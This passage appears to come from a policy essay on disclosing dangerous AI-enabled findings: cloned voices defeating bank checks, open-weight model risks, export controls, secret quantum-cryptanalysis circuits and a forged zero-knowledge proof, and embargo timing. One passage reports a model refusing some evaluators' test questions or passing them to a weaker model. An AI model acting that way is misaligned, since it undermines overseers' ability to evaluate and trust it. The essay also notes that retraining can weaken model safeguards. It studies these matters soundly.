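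Shevlane and Dafoe expect many AI findings to resemble the master keys. AI automates human activities such as talking, writing and playing poker, so it can take a person's place wherever people interact remotely. The weakness it exploits may then be an ordinary social arrangement that nobody can patch and few would want to abolish. Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary, and tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant share of cases.

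Events since 2020 have supported part of this. The hazardous findings that alarmed governments in 2026 were mostly about software and cryptography, where technical fixes exist, and the gap in DNA screening also had a software fix. But Shevlane and Dafoe assumed that vendors could often produce software patches within weeks, and by November maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Whether a flaw gets fixed depends on how much spare time the system's owners have as well as on the kind of system.

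The factors give quite different results for different findings.

| | Ordinary software bug | Gap in DNA screening | Weakness in current cryptography | Voice imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Would attackers know anyway?** | Often, and sooner now that models search code | Possibly, since anyone could run the design tools | Unknown, though other laboratories could find it | Yes |
| **Would defenders know anyway?** | Often not | In general terms | Not which methods to replace first | In general terms |
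| **Can attackers use it?** | Usually | Only with laboratory skill and money | Unknown, and perhaps only at great expense | Yes, with a short recording |
| **Is there a solution?** | A patch | Updated screening, which misses some variants | Post-quantum methods | Other identity checks for banks, and partial ones for everyone else |
| **What does it cost to spread?** | Little, if updates install automatically | Little, since few companies need it | A great deal | A moderate amount for banks, a great deal for the public |

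### Banks and cloned voices

Voice imitation fits Shevlane and Dafoe's theory best. They cite criminals who, in 2019 or earlier, used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. The trick worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, which is normally sensible.

Some banks also use software to recognize customers by voice. A customer repeats a phrase such as "My voice is my password" several times, and the software measures the recordings and stores the result as a voiceprint. On later calls, it compares the caller's voice with the voiceprint instead of asking for a security number. Banks are a promising group to warn because they are easy to find, have security staff and could check callers' identities in other ways.

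Banks got a clear warning about voice authentication on 29 March 2024, when OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from one 15-second recording. OpenAI had developed the model in late 2022 and was testing it with a few partners. Much as it had with GPT-2, it decided not to release the model widely and published recommended precautions, including phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts. This time the advice was addressed to organisations that could follow it, but it set no deadline and nobody had to reply.

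The early responses were not encouraging. Within two weeks ValidSoft, which sells voice authentication, called the advice "misguided and incorrect" in *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024). In May, Bank of Ireland said it would invest more than €34 million in its telephone and customer record systems, including new voice biometrics. The bank expected the voice checks to improve fraud protection and shorten waiting times, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*.

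BBC reporter Shari Vahl used a clone of her own voice, made from a radio interview, to get past the voice checks at two British banks, Santander and Halifax. As she recounts in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, the clone said the usual phrase, and it worked again when she played it through an ordinary iPad. Vahl was calling from her registered phone, so a criminal would also have needed to steal the phone and keep it unlocked. The account access might still have been useful to a criminal, since fraudsters who know a customer's recent transactions can pose as the bank more easily.

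Both banks answered that voice recognition was safer than the traditional checks on what a customer knows, and that it was only one layer of their security. That is a reasonable defence. A criminal can buy a mother's maiden name or trick someone into revealing it, so a bank that dropped voice checks and went back to security questions might end up less secure. Santander added that it had seen no fraud as a result of voice ID, but this isn't very reassuring, because a bank may not notice a successful imitation.

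OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the warning in July 2025 to hundreds of bankers and regulators at the US Federal Reserve. *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him as saying that accepting a voiceprint to move a lot of money was "a crazy thing to still be doing" because AI had "fully defeated that". Altman also said that withholding the technology did not make it disappear, and that some bad actor would release it. This is close to the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe reject, but Altman concluded from it that banks should prepare whatever OpenAI did with its own model.

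By then some suppliers were leaving the business. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced in May 2025 that it would end support for its Voice ID product on 20 May 2026. Google removed its equivalent from its website two months after the announcement, and Microsoft was losing interest in its own product, which had once dominated the market. Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, attributes this largely to commercial reasons, since voice checks were a marginal product for all three. Matt Smallman, a consultant whom Mitchell interviewed, also thinks better synthetic speech increased the risk to Amazon's and Google's reputations and made it easier for them to leave.

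The practice continued after they left. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, Amazon recommended another supplier, Pindrop, and let customers take their stored voice data with them. In November 2025, a customer asked Halifax to set up voice recognition, according to a decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service. Halifax refused because the customer did not meet its criteria for the service, not because it had withdrawn it. PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey* lists five large American financial firms that use voices to identify customers in 2026. One of them, TIAA, says that it has kept adapting its system to AI-generated voices and that trained staff also watch for unusual calls.

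Most banks seem to have strengthened voice checks instead of dropping them. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes combining a voice with a PIN or a security question, and using software that tries to detect synthetic speech. In October 2026 Italian banks described their countermeasures to the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. It isn't clear how much of this OpenAI caused, because banks could read about cloned voices in many other places, and Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, told them something similar in April 2025.

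Barr (2025), in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, warned that voice checks might become vulnerable. Barr did not recommend abandoning them, but wanted banks to add more advanced voice analysis, facial recognition and monitoring of customer behaviour. Barr also noted that attackers have a cost advantage. They can fail many times at little cost, while a bank has to test each defence thoroughly before using it, and a single mistake is expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe had a related worry, that attackers can practise against detectors.

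The banks' assurances to their customers are harder to defend. Halifax says on its *Voice ID* page that nobody else can use the service in a customer's place, because no two voices are the same. On the same page, it advises people who use a speech synthesiser not to enrol, since some machines have the same voice. Lloyds Bank says that only the customer can get into the account by voice, and Fidelity, an American investment company, says that a voiceprint "cannot be duplicated". That may be true of the stored data, but an impostor needs only the voice. Customers who believe these assurances have no reason to switch the service off. FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, gives a more accurate account, warning investors that criminals might use a cloned voice to defeat a firm's voice checks.

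The banks had an early warning, an alternative and enough money to adopt it, but many decided that the existing system, with some additions, was good enough. They may be right, given the fraud and delay that come with the alternatives. A finder can give a defender time, but the defender decides how to weigh the risk against the inconvenience, and customers bear part of that risk.

Changing bank software would not stop people from trusting voices on calls. Mitchell considers the greatest danger to be calls in which a synthetic voice tricks vulnerable customers into authorising a payment themselves. Companies are also vulnerable. Barr describes how thieves used a fake chief financial officer in a video meeting to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. A Ferrari executive received a call from someone convincingly imitating the chief executive, including his southern Italian accent,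 and exposed the fake by asking a personal question.

Families can prepare a similar test. GB News' *Bank issues urgent scam warning as criminals use AI voice cloning* reports that the British bank Starling suggests agreeing a "safe phrase" with close friends and relatives, though criminals might learn it. This is free, but millions of people have to hear about it, arrange it and remember it when a frightened relative seems to be calling. Detecting every synthetic voice automatically would spare them the trouble, but Shevlane and Dafoe observe that it might mean monitoring ordinary calls and wrongly flagging some of them.

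### When the author cannot recall the model

A dangerous open-weight model usually has a known developer, which should make it easier to decide whom to tell. The developer can do the most before release. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in 2025, citing safety concerns, and a finder who reached a developer during such a delay could still influence the release. After release, the developer can warn users, publish better safeguards and withhold the next version, but cannot change copies already downloaded.

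One author's caution also does little to restrain the others. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report on open-weight models, compares two developers. Anthropic had judged that its Claude Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published an updated model with few constraints, and it scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so DeepSeek's model may have been less dangerous, but nobody could be sure without a common standard.

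The people who run websites that host models for download are the next to tell. Hugging Face alone had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. A host can remove a model, add a warning or ask users to identify themselves first, which would put off casual users more than determined ones. It has to act quickly, because popular models spread fast and anyone who has a copy can upload it elsewhere. Half of the ten most downloaded text generators in July 2025 were advanced models less than a year old. Removal also takes the model away from defenders. Hugging Face's staff needed a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack on their company in July 2026.

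American politicians have begun to pressure hosts for broader reasons. The legal publication Lawfare describes a 2026 dispute over making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, in which the Treasury Secretary said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations wrote to the government to warn against broad restrictions on open models. A host that is liable for a whole category of models has a reason to remove all of them, but a finder with evidence about one model needs a host willing to judge that model on its merits.

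Unlike a download site, a cloud provider can close the account of someone running a model on its machines. The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people run them on rented computers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends acting where models meet their users, through cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. This approach is sensible for large models and careless criminals, but much less useful for a small biological design tool that runs on a laboratory's own computer. Even a cloud provider may not know what a customer is doing on a rented machine unless it inspects private work.

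People who retrain open-weight models on new data for their own purposes, and often publish the result, are easy to overlook. The Centre for Future Generations cites research showing that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards this way without noticing, and that standard tests often miss the damage. People who did this by accident would probably welcome a report, because they can correct their next version, but those who removed the safeguards on purpose would learn nothing new from it.

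Defenders are the least affected by the fact that nobody can recall the model, because their patches and screening work whichever model an attacker uses. A finder who learns that an open-weight model has a dangerous skill should probably notify defenders and the model's maker at the same time, since the maker can no longer remove the danger, which is the usual reason to notify it first. The order matters more if the model has not been released yet, because the maker could delay the release by a few weeks to give everyone else time to prepare.

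### Export controls and foreign authors

Governments can also restrict what crosses their borders, but commentators disagree about how much this achieves once weights are public. The directive of June 2026 took Fable 5 offline only because Anthropic ran the model itself and could shut it off, which no developer can do once a model's weights are published. The US rule of January 2025 that restricted exports of some model weights exempted those that anyone could download, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.

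Those who favour controls mostly want to apply them earlier. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, would focus them on advanced chips, memory, networking equipment and the know-how for building models. It argues that such controls delay China's development of frontier AI and make it more expensive. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

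Truth on the Market argues that the government should abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. An article on Just Security points out that controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* adds that broad rules may push activity into other countries and make it harder to see where models go. Another Just Security article, from 2026, says that controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when people on every continent are sharing and adapting models.

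Neither side has a way to recall published weights, so they disagree less about them than their headlines suggest. They disagree mainly about whether a shortage of chips will delay the next model enough to justify the restrictions. Neither side's policy gives much help to someone who discovers a hazardous skill in a model that is already public, because restricting chips does not remove the copies people have downloaded. A shortage could still limit how many copies an attacker can run at once, which matters for large automated attacks but hardly at all for a single question about a toxin.

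Writing to the developer is the simplest step, but it is also harder across borders. An American who sends a Chinese developer a detailed account of what its model can do might need an export licence, and sanctions on that developer could create further legal risks. The finder could avoid much of this legal trouble by saying only that a serious problem exists and describing the kind of test that revealed it, but then the developer may be unable to reproduce the result. A foreign developer may also doubt the motives of a finder with links to a rival government.

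An intermediary that both sides trusted would help, and the national AI safety institutes are the obvious candidates. The Centre for Future Generations wants them to work together because people anywhere can download an open-weight model, but it found that their priorities differed. Britain's institute concentrated on the most advanced models, Singapore's seemed more interested in particular applications, and the future of the American one was uncertain. If the author never answers, the finder can still warn hosts and defenders in other countries. Most of them need only enough detail to protect their own systems, which is usually less than the author would need to retrain the model.

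### Measuring the time gained

A patch or a new check at a bank does not prove that a warning was useful, because the defender might have acted anyway, or attackers might never have tried. To show that the warning gave the defender useful time, one would need to know when the defender heard about the danger, when the protection started working, and when attackers could first have exploited the weakness. The protection must have been working before then, and there must be some reason to think it would have come later without the warning.

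Such records are rare. The dates behind the cryptography warnings are still secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much time anyone gained. More is known about the timing for banks because OpenAI's advice was public, but banks would have to say when they changed their checks and how many cloned voices got through before and after. Their fraud figures would miss some of those voices. A regulator could get more reliable numbers by repeating Vahl's experiment every few months at many banks, with consenting customers.

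Software offers the best chance of a fair comparison, because Anthropic records when it reports each flaw and when a fix appears. Researchers could take flaws of similar severity in similar products, some reported in the spring of 2026 and others in the autumn, and count how many had patches when GLM-5.3 came out in September. They could then check which flaws attackers targeted. Without this comparison, VulnCheck's low count of exploited flaws can't show whether earlier reporting helped. Researchers would have to account for Anthropic reporting the most dangerous flaws first and maintainers fixing those faster.

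For DNA screening, the most direct evidence would be an order for a redesigned toxin that the updated software stopped but the old software would have missed. Synthesis companies could look for such orders by running the old version on the orders they have refused since the update. If they found none, that would be harder to interpret, because the laboratory tests suggest that few attackers could have made a working protein anyway.

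## Can a warning that leaves out the method stay secret and be believed?

A finder can announce a danger but keep the method private, to try to help defenders without helping attackers. Google did this with its code-breaking circuits, and Anthropic with most of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. But people may not believe a warning they cannot check, and someone else may work out the method anyway. Some researchers have therefore asked whether saying nothing would be better.

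### The case for saying nothing

Google's result reminded the computer scientist Scott Aaronson of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. In 1940 they calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs and did not publish the figure, although others had openly published results on nuclear fission only a year earlier. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson asks whether quantum computing will soon reach the same point.

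Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, met similar objections to publishing them. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that large quantum computers might exist within years, and that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. Publishing a better attack could then help attackers more than defenders.

Silence also gives rivals nothing to work from. Ivezic (2026) points out in *The Coming CRQC Blackout* that a laboratory that announces a result but hides the method still reveals that a solution exists, how good it is and who has it. Ivezic gives two examples of secrets that lasted much longer. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept its work classified until 1997. IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, in 1974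 and kept quiet at the NSA's request. Academics did not rediscover it until the late 1980s.

GCHQ's secret is a weaker example than it looks because academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and after that the classification mostly hid who had thought of them first.

The main objection to silence is that people cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of. Frisch and Peierls told the British government, and the public could have done little with their figure. People who rely on elliptic curves, by contrast, can switch to post-quantum methods, but this takes years, and they decide how fast to move partly from published estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) say in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, the full paper on Google's result, that people may think they can wait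 if those estimates are too high.

In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson recounts a reply from the cryptographer Nadia Heninger, who said that her field had debated for decades whether to publish and had come down strongly in favour, often after a 90-day wait. Her arguments moved him towards publication. On the same day that Google released its estimates, the quantum computing company Oratomic published its own in full, arguing that credible numbers were better than speculation.

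Ivezic expects governments and company lawyers to choose silence, but on balance prefers openness, partly because secrecy helps frauds. Some companies already claim to have broken strong encryption, and critics can expose them by asking for a paper that supports the claim. If everyone believes that laboratories are withholding their best results, these companies will have an excuse for not producing one.

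### What Google proved

As a compromise, Google published its estimates with a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Google's statement was about point addition, which combines two points on an elliptic curve to produce a third. Its version of Shor's algorithm does 28 large point additions, which make up nearly all of the computation, so Google only had to prove a statement about a circuit for one of them.

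Babbush and colleagues produced the proof in four steps:

1. They published a hash of the secret circuit, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the circuit.
2. A program used the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so the team could not pick easy ones.
3. The program simulated the circuit on every input, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can do this, because point addition alone does not require a quantum computer.
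4. Other software turned the record of that run into a short proof that the program had finished successfully. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

The smaller of the two circuits used at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for one addition. If it gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99<sup>9,024</sup>, or about 2<sup>-130</sup>. Shor's algorithm still works if a few answers are wrong. Each addition also needs 3 × 2<sup>16</sup> gates to look up stored values, which gives a total for the whole attack of

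28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 81 million gates,

comfortably within the 90 million that Google announced.

Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* lists several things the proof left open. The proof does not cover the rest of Shor's algorithm, though the remaining steps are standard. It also does not show that half a million physical qubits would be enough, since this depends on keeping error rates low in a machine far larger than any that exists. Outsiders also can't look for mistakes or improvements in the circuit, because they can't see it.

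Symbolic Software, a cryptography firm, called the result "a strong signal that is not yet conclusive evidence" but still advised its clients to design all new systems around post-quantum methods. Preparing too early wastes some money, but a delay may expose data that can never be made secret again.

### The damage from a false alarm

Google had a particular reason to offer proof, because a false alarm can hurt the owners of a cryptocurrency even if nobody can break its cryptography. Bitcoin has no company behind it that can reverse a fraudulent payment or reassure customers, as a bank can, and its price depends on confidence in the system. Babbush and Neven write that an unscientific estimate can therefore amount to an attack. Someone who had bet on a fall in the price could profit from publishing one.

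For the same reason, Babbush and colleagues also explained what was safe. For instance, quantum computers do not threaten the way Bitcoin's miners confirm transactions, although many people believe they do.

### A forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which Google's software accepted as genuine. The proof appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits, about half as many operations as Google's, and no Toffoli gates.

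The circuit was fake. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the circuit exploited two errors in the program that tested it. The program did not check that each instruction had a valid code, and a chosen invalid code made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let a circuit use the same qubit as both input and output, which made it possible to erase the qubit's value. Real quantum circuits can't do this, and being able to do it made the fake one much easier to design. The fake circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's.

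Google corrected the program and released a revised paper in mid-April. Its circuits had not changed, and Trail of Bits agreed that the errors did not affect the scientific claims. But for two weeks, nobody could have used Google's software to tell a genuine proof from a forgery. People who believed Google then were relying on its reputation, whether they realised it or not. A less scrupulous group could have used the same errors to start a panic.

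Trail of Bits found the errors only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for using it. Trail of Bits concludes that a zero-knowledge proof does not remove the need for trust, since readers have to trust a large amount of software instead of the scientists' judgement about the circuit.

### The evidence for Mythos Preview

Anthropic asked for more trust than Google did when it announced Mythos Preview in April. It said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, but it described only a few. It said more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so publishing the rest would have put the software's users at risk.

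Anthropic did release some figures. Starry Hope's *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing* reports that the model produced working attacks on Firefox 181 times in a test where an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Human reviewers also examined 198 of the model's flaw reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

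Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned against accepting the claims without knowing how often the model raised false alarms and how the reviewers had worked. Her warning was reasonable, because agreement about severity does not show how many reports were wrong. A security blogger, in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, found no total number of flaws, no list of them and no false-alarm rate in the cybersecurity section of Anthropic's 244-page document about the model.

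Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called the excitement "BS from self-delusion". According to Telecom Live, he was responding to the security company Aisle's claim that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. But if Aisle was right, that was a reason for more concern about software security.

Outside testing has since supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than this trend predicted. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company's network. That network had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes, so the test does not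 show that the model could break into a well-guarded one.

The claim about thousands of flaws has also held up fairly well, since outside reviewers later confirmed most of the findings they examined. LeCun's dismissal now looks wrong. Khlaaf's objection was sound when she made it, but the reviewers' results have partly resolved it.

Google published a mathematical proof for one circuit, but Anthropic could not have done the same for the model's general skill. A test by a trusted outsider, like the institute's, is probably the closest equivalent. Without such an arrangement, restrictions on a model also make the model harder to check. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 in June, because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

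Ivezic suggests a simpler test for people who claim to have broken a cipher. They could forge a signature for a key that nobody gave them, or factor one of the large numbers that cryptographers have published as challenges. This would prove the claim without revealing the method, but it would reveal which algorithm was weak. It would not have suited Anthropic and OpenAI in December, since they wanted to keep that secret too.

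### How soon others catch up

Google's circuits stayed secret for 63 days. On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria published a design with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's (*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, 2026). The code was public, so anyone could test the design. This gave away the secret, but it also provided the independent confirmation that Symbolic Software had asked for in the spring.

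Gidney was not surprised, because four months before the announcement Google had published a more compact way of multiplying numbers on a quantum computer, as part of research on a different algorithm. Multiplication is also the part of point addition that takes the most computing resources, so Schrottenloher could work out the main ideas from Google's earlier papers. A laboratory that wanted to hide the circuits for longer would also have had to hide its work on multiplication.

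Gidney gives three further reasons to expect such secrets to fail. Announcing a secret draws attention to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that a little publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Finally, criminals and hostile governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly."

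The publicity led to an open contest in which more than 100 participants, helped by AI agents, competed to shrink a circuit for point addition. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best score was less than half of Google's. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) reports that the leading entry on 12 November used 1,227 qubits and 722,917 Toffoli gates. The comparison with Google is inexact, because the contest sets a slightly easier version of the task. Even so, outsiders had gone from having no such circuit to improving on Google's in less than four months. One of the contest's organisers, Justin Drake, also co-wrote Google's paper.

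Other developers matched Mythos Preview even faster. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available. OpenAI's safeguards still kept the public from using some of that skill, and an open-weight model with similar abilities, GLM-5.3, took about five months to appear. GLM-5.3 has since helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, according to TechSpot (2026).

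| Finding | Had the finder announced it? | Who matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | No | Academics | More than ten years |
| GPT-2 | Yes | Students, who published their version | Six months |
| Google's circuits | Yes | Schrottenloher | 63 days |
| Mythos Preview's hacking skill | Yes | OpenAI, with a hosted model | 23 days or less |
| Mythos Preview's hacking skill | Yes | Zhipu AI, with an open-weight model | About five months |
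| Software flaws found with AI | Usually not | Other people using AI | Often the same day |

These cases are too few to give a reliable average, and people are more likely to hear about secrets that came out than about those that were kept. The cases also differ in how the second team reached its result. Schrottenloher set out to match figures that Google had published. OpenAI is very unlikely to have built GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement made three weeks earlier, so Anthropic's silence would not have delayed it. Saying nothing may avoid prompting imitators, but it cannot stop a rival already working on the same problem.

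The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who found a software flaw with the help of AI to "treat it as public", because several researchers tend to report such flaws at once. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, complained that these duplicate reports had made its private security mailing list almost unmanageable. He says in TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret".

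By contrast, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, reports little evidence of duplicates after the company sent about a dozen flaws to one major project. That is a small sample from a company with an interest in reporting flaws, while the Linux developers see reports from many finders. But the Linux developers' experience mostly concerns people who use the same widely available tools. Flaws that only a restricted model can find may stay hidden until other developers have a model as good.

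### How long an embargo should last

An embargo protects people only while attackers lack the finding. If attackers are likely to have it in two months, a two-year embargo will probably leave most defenders uninformed for 22 months after attackers have it, even if the repair takes two years.

Babbush and colleagues defend withholding the circuits on the grounds that finders often wait longer to publish a flaw that is hard to fix, such as one in computer hardware. Replacing elliptic curves is hard, and Google does not plan to finish its own move to post-quantum cryptography until 2029. But the secret lasted only 63 days, a small part of that time. Losing it did little immediate harm, mainly because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run the circuits.

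As a compromise, the Linux developers want people to openly report software flaws they find with AI, so that everyone can start on the repair, but to withhold the code that triggers them. An attacker then has to work out how to trigger the flaw, and other finders learn that somebody has already reported it. This suits a project that can write a patch in days, but it would be riskier for equipment that owners can update only once a year.

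For findings that take longer to deal with, the announcement may shorten the time available. Before going public, the finder should therefore brief the people who have the most work to do. The finder could also publish less precise figures. A company deciding whether to replace its cryptography by 2029 or 2035 does not need to know that a circuit uses 1,175 qubits, but a competitor can use that number as a target. Google could not easily have left the number out, though, because a vaguer claim would have been harder to prove and easier to dismiss.

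A finder should also say when the embargo will end. Trail of Bits argues that a zero-knowledge proof cannot replace eventually publishing the details, since defenders use those details too. One sensible rule would be to publish the method when a fix is widely in use, a set period runs out, or somebody else publishes it, whichever comes first.

Anthropic and OpenAI have set no such date for the weaknesses they announced in December. Their secrecy is easier to justify than Google's if the attack runs on ordinary computers, as Valsorda suspects, because an attacker could then use it immediately. But a third laboratory may soon find the method too. If the two companies take until June 2027 to replace the old cryptography in their own systems, the method will have to stay secret about three times as long as Google's circuits did just to protect those systems. Most other organisations will need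 more time.
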